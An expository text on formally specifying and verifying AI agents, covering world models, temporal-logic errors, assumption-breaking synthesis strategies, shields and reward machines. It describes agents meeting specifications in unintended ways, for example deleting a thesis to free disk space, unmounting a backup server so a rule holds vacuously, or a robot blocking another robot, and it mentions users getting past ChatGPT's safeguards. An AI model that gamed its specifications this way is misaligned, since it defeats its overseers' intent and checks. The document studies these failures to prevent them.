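He adds that a program could carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that might change it. Looking is easy in the disk example, though few irreversible actions are so easy to test. After the backup, the agent can read the tape back, compare it with the folder and delete the folder only if the two match. This catches the tape from the radiator and many other faults that nobody listed.

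### Things the model has no word for

The disk model has a fluent for whether a backup exists, but none for where the tape is kept. Copying an unpublished thesis to a tape in an open cupboard therefore leads to the same state in the model as copying it to a tape in a locked safe. Reading the tape back to check the copy won't show who else can read it.

More generally, let α map each real situation w to the set of fluents true in it. If α(w) = α(w′), every formula built from those fluents has the same truth value in w and w′, so no goal, constraint, norm or penalty written in that vocabulary can rank one situation above the other. The administrator can't forbid the open cupboard because no formula in the language describes it, and an agent that minimises changes to fluents has no reason to avoid it either.

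Adding a fluent called "private" fixes this case once someone has thought of it. A harder case comes from the comments on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A developer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, through a series of innocent-looking requests, the developer would have to describe the server, including the bug. The developer could instead require that the program affect nothing outside itself, but then it couldn't do any useful work.

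Restricting which machines the agent may contact is often the best compromise. The specification has to name only the permitted machines. The restriction keeps the agent away from all the others, however they might fail, but it doesn't help if the bug is on a permitted machine.

### Symbols that are wrong about the world

Even when a fluent has a name, something has to set its value. Suppose the disk agent marks the thesis as backed up whenever the backup program reports success. If the program copies the link to the folder instead of the folder itself, it may still report success. The agent then deletes the only copy of the thesis. Its records show no violation of the backup rule, because in practice the rule only stops it from deleting the thesis until the program reports success.

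A robot's camera and classifier can make the same kind of mistake about whether a person is in the way. Small error rates keep losses low only if the agent's choices are independent of the errors. In that case, if 1 backup in 200 fails and the report misses 1 failure in 10, the agent loses about one thesis in 2,000. But suppose there are two backup commands, and the faster one copies only links but produces the same report. A planner that looks for the quickest plan will use the faster command every time and lose every thesis.

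Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn of the same effect in safety specifications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations but no longer match them when a system optimises for the substitute.

### Proving safety relative to a model

Despite this, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems in critical roles should come with quantitative safety guarantees, and that testing can't provide strong enough ones. Testers can miss failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three components:

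- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world, including what the modellers are unsure of.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if possible by overestimating what might happen. A STRIPS model, a goal with constraints and a verified plan checker together form a small version of this design.

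The proposal ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, to opaque learned simulators, to causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. One kind of specification uses logical formulas whose terms are neural networks trained to recognise human concepts, so a proof about "harm" would depend on what the network classifies as harm.

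People are too complicated to model both readably and accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A wider set makes the model more trustworthy but reduces what can be proved. In the disk example, the model could allow the student to edit or delete any file at any time. The administrator could still prove that the agent never deletes a folder without first comparing it with the tape, but could no longer prove that the thesis survives.

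They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. Switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so the system needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. Monitoring helps with surprises that show up in what the monitor measures, but a tape in an open cupboard wouldn't show up there.

### Can anyone write an adequate model?

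Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't cause the software to fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk.

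Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The modeller would also need measurements to start from, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. The social world may be even harder to model. A chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds a model of misinformation should include.

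Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the three components only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in practice with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but ε must be very small when n is large. A disk agent that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. To be 99% sure of a safe year, the administrator needs ε to be below about 2 in 100 million. Showing that from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 300 years of operation without a model error, or one year with 300 identical agents in similar offices.

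They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But the system's knowledge might be contained in a neural network that nobody can audit. Guaranteeing safety also requires more knowledge than causing harm, because the model must cover every way harm could happen rather than just one.

The most general reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because a regulator can then dispute a particular assumption. Tests on the real system, however, can reveal facts nobody thought to write down. A trial restore would expose the faulty backup even if the modeller did not know about links. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both a world model and tests.

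Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, answered Dickson in the comments. He argued that engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved, and that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. Another commenter doubted that the theory helps much, because engineers mostly rely on measurements and overbuild to dampen effects they can't model. The commenter thought that someone who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea how water freezes under pressure.

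The dispute is partly about which guarantees people want. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the proof doesn't require a model of the human body, but it doesn't protect against a new virus. They also propose a system that would bound the risk of harm from any given sequence, and Dickson's criticism of that proposal seems right. Such guarantees are most believable when the rule concerns the system's own outputs or when the designers control the system's surroundings, and much less believable when the harm depends on what happens in people's bodies or minds.

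### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop the modelling language and proof checker, another would develop the machine learning, and another would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks.

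In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. Ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without a dedicated team. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service, but by then companies were making high-risk models openly available.

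Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that early international agreement on gatekeepers now seems less likely than before. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and to try it first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to verify security-critical components or attack them.

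The results so far are mostly groundwork. A project on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with industrial partners. In the revised plan, the toolkit and its demonstrations are still goals for the period to the end of 2027. The plan's best evidence that verified software can withstand attack comes from an older American military programme, in which verified components resisted sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter.

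The move to cybersecurity makes modelling easier, because software is already a system of symbols, but a model of the program alone still leaves out the physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited these properties to break into formally verified systems. Ammann expects that if AI agents make proofs easy to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.

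## When the formula and the intention come apart

If proofs become easy to produce, as Ammann expects, a lot will depend on whether people can check a specification. Even with a perfect world model, the author may misunderstand the formula, or may understand it correctly but find that the agent makes it true in a way nobody wanted. Better notation and better checks can reduce misunderstandings, but they do little about unwanted solutions, because the fault is in what the author asked for.

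### How people misread temporal logic

A speaker at a research talk on robot planning made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL. Two researchers at the talk wondered how common such mistakes were, and *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the surveys that followed. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions. The team then gave the questions that had revealed the most confusion to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

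Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later surveyed students on a course about LTLf and people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics. They also surveyed beginners on an embedded systems course, before and after a lecture on LTL. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
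|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 LTLf students (2023) | 16% | 21% |
| 18 LTLf students (2024) | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium participants | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before the lecture | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

Every group found writing formulas harder than reading them. Difficulty with writing is the more serious problem, because a planner will try to satisfy a wrong formula just as it would a correct one.

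These rates probably exaggerate how often a careful engineer makes mistakes. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, the symposium participants were short of time, and nobody was supposed to test a formula before submitting it. Teaching also seems to help. The 2023 group of LTLf students got 92% of the answers right on the earlier survey's LTL questions. But the questions were about three lights, and a specification for a working agent would be much longer.

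The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always" (□). Suppose the administrator wants a warning whenever the disk is more than 90% full, and writes above-90 → warn. This formula constrains only the first step, so if the disk starts at 89%, the agent never has to warn, even if the disk later fills up. The correct version is □(above-90 → warn).

"Until" caused trouble too. About half of the 57 logic students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, believed that x U y can be true even if y never happens. The first attempt at the backup rule, thesis U thesis-backed-up, failed for the same reason. Other participants thought that x has to become false once y is true. In *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues present this as a choice between two readings of "x until y" that both sound natural in English. They are turning these findings into a tutoring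 program.

Another mistake is harder to see. Suppose the agent should back up the thesis exactly once, and the administrator writes

◇(backup ∧ X□¬backup).

This formula requires a last backup but allows any number before it. Fourteen people in the second set of surveys made this mistake when asked to write "red is on exactly once". A correct version for infinite traces is (¬backup) U (backup ∧ X□¬backup). On a finite trace, an agent that makes its only backup at the last step violates even this version, because there is no next step.

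Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula changes it. A planner's action descriptions work that way because of the STRIPS assumption, so an administrator who uses both notations could understandably make the same mistake. LTL has no such convention, so if a formula doesn't mention the thesis at step 5, the thesis may or may not be on the disk at that step.

Experienced people still make these mistakes. One common wrong answer was (□red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues describe it as unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, because "until" requires nothing of its left-hand side when its right-hand side already holds.

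### Approving a specification that allows failure

Reviewing a specification, unlike translating one, requires deciding whether every plan that satisfies it would be acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on this task, most of whom had little or no training in formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numerical quantities and time limits.

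Each participant answered 30 questions about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each question showed the starting position and a specification for the blue team. The participant chose among three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan satisfies it, or some plans that satisfy it let blue lose.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

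People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident even when they were wrong. Showing the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for humans to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

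The game was new to everyone and the training was short, so the 45% is weak evidence of how an engineer would do on a familiar system. The bias is more worrying, because a reviewer's main task is to find the plan that shouldn't be allowed. For example, an administrator who reads the goal {below-90} can easily think of a good plan, deleting the cache and the logs, and approve the goal on that basis. Only someone who looks for a bad plan will notice that the goal also allows deleting the thesis.

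### Letting a language model write the formula

Most users would rather write their instructions in English and let a language model translate them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck in making LLM agents safe. Its main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

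Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), a benchmark that pairs 145,918 planning problems with English descriptions. The tasks are to stack blocks, carry balls between rooms and paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, such as which block is on which, while others summarise, as in "invert each stack".

The 24.8% figure is for GPT-4o, which had no extra training for the task. A program could parse 96.1% of its files, and a planner could solve 94.4% of them. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after fine-tuning on examples from the benchmark. Because the figures come from two models under different conditions, the range between them isn't an estimate of how well language models translate in general.

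Both models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so neither figure represents what models can do in 2026, even though a 2026 review leads with them. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin and give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

Many of the failures occurred because the models declared types for objects, such as "b1 is a block", in problems whose domain had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. A file with unwanted types may still describe the right goal, so the models probably understood more of the tasks than the 24.8% accuracy suggests.

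Translation into temporal logic is harder to assess. The review by Dantas and colleagues includes five studies of it, published between 2023 and 2026, but three of these are about translating requirements in general and involve no planning agent. According to the review, the output is typically a valid formula but often has the wrong meaning.

### Why a solvable problem can be the wrong problem

A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's files, but only 24.8% of the files passed the benchmark's test of meaning. That gap is likely to matter for longer than either number. About three in four of the solvable files failed the test, and earlier evaluations often counted such files as successes because they checked only whether a planner could find a plan.

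Suppose the user writes "get the disk below 90% but keep the thesis", and the model produces the goal {below-90}. The file is valid PDDL, and a planner solves it by deleting the thesis. Every program in the chain has worked correctly on the problem it was given, but that problem omitted the user's requirement to keep the thesis. Leaving out a requirement usually makes a problem easier to solve, so a test for solvability will tend to miss this kind of error.

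Comparing the text with a correct answer doesn't work either. In the original disk model, the goals {below-90, thesis} and {used-88, thesis} share only one fluent. But the agent can keep the thesis and get below 90% only by deleting both the cache and the logs, which leaves the disk at 88%. The same reachable state satisfies both goals, so they are equivalent. The goals {below-90} and {used-88} look just as similar but are not equivalent, because a disk at 82% satisfies only the first.

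Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that can tell these cases apart. It turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, and adds to the goal every fact that must be true in all the goal states the agent can reach. It then checks whether it can pair the objects in the two graphs so that the graphs match. When a description doesn't say which blocks to use, the program accepts any choice. The test takes about 12 milliseconds per example, but only because the researchers worked out by hand how to find the missing facts quickly in each of their three domains.

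### Checks on a translation

An equivalence test needs a correct translation to compare with, and a user who had one wouldn't need another. The user could instead compare two independent translations. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, they may share a mistake, which is quite likely when they come from the same model.

Translating the formula back into English relies on people being better at reading formulas than writing them. But the English can keep the ambiguity that caused the error. For thesis U thesis-backed-up, a model might well write "the thesis stays on the disk until there is a backup". An administrator who wanted only the prohibition would approve it, because it is the sentence they had in mind. The participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment also did no better with English text than with formulas. A back-translation helps more if it states the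 formula's consequences, such as "an agent that never makes a backup violates this rule".

Example traces show users the consequences of a formula. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), generates a signal that satisfies the formula a user has just written. On seeing the signal, the user often notices that the formula doesn't match what they intended, and revises it. The tool was built for beginners, but the paper reports that it also helped people with a background in logic, including the paper's authors.

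A randomly chosen example may not expose the error, though, because almost any trace that satisfies thesis U thesis-backed-up looks fine. The error shows up in a trace that the formula rejects, in which the agent deletes the cache and the logs and never touches the thesis.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose examples for exactly this purpose. Their program keeps a list of all LTLf formulas, up to some size, that fit the user's answers so far. It then repeats these steps:

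1. It takes its current best guess and a rival formula from the list.
2. It looks for a trace that satisfies one but not the other. If none exists, the two are equivalent, and it discards the rival.
3. It shows the trace to the user, who says only whether that behaviour is acceptable.
4. It removes every formula that conflicts with the answer. If this removes the current guess, the rival takes its place.

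In their example, a robot should deliver each object it picks up before picking up the next. At one point the program's candidate formula requires only that a delivery come at some point after each pickup. The program shows the user a trace with two pickups in a row and then one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which eliminates the candidate and leaves the intended formula. The process took 20 answers, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in English that a delivery should follow a pickup.

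The program identified all 36 target formulas in the tests when it compared every rival, sometimes starting from millions of candidates. On average it needed fewer than seven answers beyond an initial ten, which seems a reasonable amount of work for a rule that protects someone's thesis.

But the "user" in these tests was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake. A real administrator who mislabels one trace would permanently remove the intended formula from the list. The method also can't find a formula larger than the limit, or one about a fluent nobody included, such as where the tape is kept.

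### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

Suppose now that the administrator understands the specification perfectly. It contains the rule

□(marked → ◇backup),

which requires that whenever someone marks the thesis folder as important, a backup eventually follows. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. An agent that removes the "mark as important" button from the screen therefore satisfies the rule without making a backup, because nobody can mark anything. Logicians call this vacuous truth.

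A program can detect vacuous satisfaction by replacing the part of the formula that should matter with "false" and checking again. Here this gives □(marked → false), which is equivalent to □¬marked. If the agent's behaviour also satisfies this stronger formula, the requirement to make a backup played no part in the original result. Researchers have published methods for finding vacuous results since at least the 1990s.

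Some formulas are vacuous in every case. An administrator who wants a backup every second night might write

□(backup → X(¬backup ∧ X backup)).

The rule works on an infinite trace, because each backup is followed by another two nights later. On a finite trace, the last backup would also need one after it, so only traces without backups can satisfy the formula. Seven answers in the second set of surveys by Greenman and colleagues missed this problem in a formula of the same shape about a red light.

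A designer can find errors like this before any agent runs by checking whether some trace both satisfies the formula and contains a backup. If none does, the formula needs to be re-examined. *STLSat* (2026) notes that earlier work on signal temporal logic reduced several such questions to tests of whether a formula can be true at all. Besides vacuity, these questions cover validity (whether a formula is true whatever the agent does) and redundancy (whether one requirement adds nothing to the others).

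A vacuous result isn't always bad. A smart home that must evacuate its occupants whenever there is a fire satisfies that rule vacuously on every day without one. Whether the result is a problem depends on why the "if" part is false. The earthquake agent that never tests its water has no recorded violations, and neither does an agent whose water is always clean. A vacuity check would flag both, and somebody would have to find out which kind of agent it had flagged.

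### The agent that unmounts the server

This problem becomes serious when a specification has the form A ⇒ G, where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what the agent guarantees in return. No agent can promise regular backups if the backup server never works, so the administrator writes

□◇reachable → □◇backup.

In words, if the backup server is reachable again and again, the agent makes backups again and again. The environment determines whether the server is up. But a computer can reach the server only while it is mounted, meaning connected to the computer's file system, and the agent is able to mount and unmount it. Compare three strategies:

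| Strategy | The server is up again and again | The server goes down for good |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it mounted and back up whenever it is reachable | A true, G true: formula true | A false: formula true |
| Keep it mounted and never back up | A true, G false: formula false | A false: formula true |
| Unmount it at once and never remount it | A false: formula true | A false: formula true |

The agent that unmounts the server wins in every case without ever making a backup, so its strategy meets the definition of a winning strategy just as well as one that makes the backups.

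In the tape drive example, the designer could move the backup rule outside the conditional. Here the agent can't guarantee backups unconditionally, so the assumption has to stay, and this time the agent itself can violate it.

Synthesis programs do produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with a robot in a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so the robot can cross between rows only in the middle column. It must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot shares the maze, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners.

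The sensible solution is for the robots to take turns in the middle column. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a standard synthesis program, it produced a different strategy. If the other robot moves to the upper row, the first robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off immediately, the first one parks in the middle and stays there. Either way, the other robot can't keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption is false and the specification is true without the first robot ever having to reach the upper left corner.

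### Keeping the assumption achievable

The administrator could forbid unmounting, which takes little effort and is sensible when there is only one way to break an assumption. But the agent might also be able to change the server's password, disable the network card or fill the server with junk, so the administrator again faces the difficulty of listing every harmful action.

Majumdar and colleagues instead require the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite history the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that makes its "again and again" assumptions true. The agent that unmounts the server fails this test because nothing the server does afterwards can make it reachable. The agent that keeps the server mounted passes, however long the server has been down. In the maze, their method finds the strategy of taking turns.

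The method requires modest extra computation. It applies to GR(1) specifications, in which A and G each combine safety properties with conditions that must hold again and again. The usual algorithm repeats a calculation within three nested loops and the new one uses four, but the worst-case running time of both grows with the square of the number of states. The method does not cover full LTL, so a designer may have to simplify the specification to fit GR(1).

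The designer also has to accept that some problems no longer have solutions. Suppose the backup program is broken and no backup can succeed. Under A ⇒ G, the agent can still win by unmounting the server. But no non-conflicting strategy exists, because the server could be reachable again and again without a backup ever succeeding. The synthesis program therefore reports failure, which is more useful than a strategy that hides the fault.

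Testing whether a strategy is non-conflicting is also harder, because the answer depends on what else could have happened, and a single trace doesn't record that. A log may show that the server was never reachable after Tuesday, but not whether it could have been. An inspector therefore needs the strategy itself, and no LTL formula about traces can replace the non-conflicting requirement.

The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the agent only has to leave the environment some way to make the assumption true, even if that is unlikely to happen. An agent might mount the server for one minute every night and make a backup if the server is up. The environment can always make the assumption true by having the server up at that minute, so the strategy is non-conflicting even if the server restarts every night at exactly that time.

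### Other ways to treat an assumption

Cooperative synthesis, which Majumdar and colleagues discuss as an alternative, first looks for a strategy that makes both A and G true. No such strategy exists for the disk, because the server might never come up. The method then looks for weaker guarantees, down to a strategy that achieves G only if the environment helps in the right way. It handles a broader range of specifications than GR(1), but it is slower than methods designed for GR(1). The designer must also check which level of cooperation the result depends on, because a strategy that needs the server to be up at one particular minute is much less useful than one that can use any minute.

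Two related methods make stronger demands. In an obliging game, the agent must leave the environment able to meet its assumptions and must also achieve its own goal when those assumptions fail. That would be ideal, but it is impossible for the disk, because there can be no backups without a server. Assume-admissible synthesis instead supposes that the environment has its own goals and never uses a dominated strategy, in the sense used earlier for best-effort strategies. It requires solving two synthesis problems instead of one. It also relies on a stronger assumption than that of Majumdar and colleagues, who assume only that the environment will meet its assumptions if nobody prevents it.

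In their work on synthesis under assumptions, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues treat the assumption A as the set of environment strategies that make A true whatever the agent does, rather than as a condition that a trace may or may not meet. The agent must achieve G against every strategy in the set. Since A holds under all of these strategies, the agent can't win by breaking it.

For this to work, the set must contain at least one strategy. If it were empty, every agent would succeed against all of its members, which would be vacuous truth again. So a designer has to check that the environment can guarantee A by itself. "The server is reachable again and again" fails this check, since the agent can unmount the server. "The server is up again and again" passes, and leads to

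□◇up → □◇backup.

If the server keeps coming up, an agent that unmounts it now violates the specification, because the assumption is true and no backups happen. The new formula also works with an ordinary synthesis program. The administrator's mistake was to state the original assumption in terms of something the agent partly controls.

Finding such a formula isn't always easy. In the maze, the other robot can't guarantee that it will reach its corners, because the first robot can block it. The assumption would have to be something like "if the way is clear often enough, the other robot reaches its corners", and "clear" would need an exact definition, since crossing the maze takes several moves. The check is also a synthesis problem, with the roles of agent and environment swapped, so for LTL it can be as hard as the original. Majumdar and colleagues' method lets the designer keep the simple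 assumption.

The guarantee also covers only environments that keep A true whatever the agent does, and a human administrator may not do that. If the agent's backups slow down the office network every morning, someone may switch the server off, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

All these methods protect the assumption, but an agent can also satisfy the guarantee without doing what the administrator intended. "Backups again and again" is true if the agent copies the same empty folder to the server every night. The server stays mounted, so the assumption is true and the result isn't vacuous, but the thesis still has no backup. The administrator can fix this particular case by writing "the current version of the thesis" into G, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

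## Imposing a specification on a trained policy

Planners and synthesis programs take a specification and search for behaviour that satisfies it. Many agents instead learn a policy by trial and error. A policy is a function that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

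The trained policy may be a neural network, which has no goal G that an administrator could edit. Training is also hazardous, because the agent learns which actions are bad by taking them. That leaves the designer two ways to impose a rule. A separate program can block actions that break the rule before they take effect, or the designer can build the rule into the rewards and hope that training produces a policy that obeys it.

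### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one from a safety formula and an abstract model of the environment. The model can be very coarse, as long as it allows for everything the real environment might do.

Suppose an office robot moves along a corridor of five cells, and can go left, go right or stay. Cell 5 is a stairwell, and the rule is □¬stairwell. Cells 1 and 2 are dry, and the robot moves as commanded there. Cells 3 and 4 are wet, so whatever the robot tries there, it may slide one cell to the right. The robot gets a reward for reaching a parcel in cell 4.

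The shield needs the winning region, the set of cells from which the robot can avoid the stairwell for ever, however slippery the floor turns out to be. In the tape drive game, the computation started from the goal and added positions. For a safety formula, it starts from every cell that isn't a violation and removes cells:

1. Start with {1, 2, 3, 4}.
2. Remove cell 4, because every action there may end in the stairwell. This leaves {1, 2, 3}.
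3. Remove cell 3, because every action there may end in cell 4. This leaves {1, 2}.
4. Stop, because in cells 1 and 2 the robot can always stay where it is.

The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a cell in the winning region. In cell 2, the policy chooses "right" because it has learned that the parcel brings a reward. The shield replaces this with "stay", although cell 3 is two cells away from the stairwell. A filter that checked only one step ahead would let the robot go on to cell 4, where it has no safe action.

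Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. They block an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, it could lead to a violation that the agent can no longer rule out. But this can still be a lot of interference. The shield ignores probabilities, so the robot never gets the parcel, even if it slides only once in a million steps. More recent work, such as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), looks for guarantees about the probability of a violation instead. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action.)

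There are two ways to connect a shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action that the policy has chosen and replaces it if necessary, which also works for a policy that has finished training. When a post-posed shield is used during training, the designer has to decide whether to assign a rejected action a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. Assigning the replacement's reward gives the learner no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with penalties, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so a post-posed shield has to stay on after training.

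The paper's hot water tank example shows that a shield may have to block an action seconds before it would cause a violation. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter each second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate would fill the tank to 100. Nobody had to work out this limit, since it follows from the formula and the model, which together give a game with 602 states.

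In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The policy was a neural network that received the car's position and heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was less than 60 pixels from a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the other tests, shielded agents also did at least as well as unshielded ones. These were all games and small simulations that the researchers could model suitably, so they are better evidence that shields don't hinder learning than that a designer could build one for a real car.

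### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield prevents all violations if the agent starts in the winning region and the model is right. Suppose a pipe bursts and cell 2 becomes wet too. The robot tries to stay in cell 2, as the shield requires, but slides into cell 3, a move the model rules out.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game then moves to a "paradise" state, which counts as a permanent win for the agent because the agent only has to behave correctly in environments that match the model. Every action is a winning move in paradise, so the shield stops blocking anything. The robot is now free to go right, even though going left might have saved it. Specifications of the form A ⇒ G have this same weakness. A designer would do better to have the mismatch trigger a switch to a backup controller, since it shows that the shield's model is false.

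Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable because whether an action is safe depends on what it does. Other researchers have tried to weaken this requirement. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites methods for environments that the agent can only partly observe and for environments with unknown dynamics.

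### Reward machines

No single action violates a requirement such as ◇below-90, so a shield can't make an agent meet it. The rewards have to do that. An ordinary reward function is Markovian, which means that the reward depends only on the latest action and the states before and after it. If a robot has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office, arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the robot visited the coffee machine first. A Markovian function can't make that distinction unless the state records whether the robot has the coffee.

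Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the missing memory with a finite automaton that outputs rewards. A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a set of events, such as "reached the coffee machine", and the events move the automaton from state to state. In their example, the robot must also avoid breaking the decorations in the building:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
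|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | gets coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (no coffee) | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | reaches the office | end | 1 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state. The policy chooses an action based on the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine, much as the planner searched over pairs of world states and automaton states. The robot can therefore turn towards the coffee machine in u₀ and towards the office in u₁, even in the same corridor.

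The learner can also see the machine, which most methods would hide from it, so it can learn more from each step. If the robot enters the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but it can work out from the machine that the same step would have given a reward of 1 in state u₁. The designer can also have a program give part of the reward early, for progress from u₀ to u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on small grid worlds and continuous control problems, and report that agents which used the machine's structure needed less experience and ended up with better policies.

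A reward machine only discourages violations, and even a perfectly trained agent may commit them. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay. A 30-step route to the office is safe, and a 10-step route carries a 5% chance of breaking a vase. The safe route is worth 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 and the short one is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, so the best policy takes the short route and breaks a vase on one trip in 20. A penalty of 3 for each vase would reverse this choice but, like the weighted backup rule in PDDL3, it would still allow a violation when the gain outweighed the penalty.

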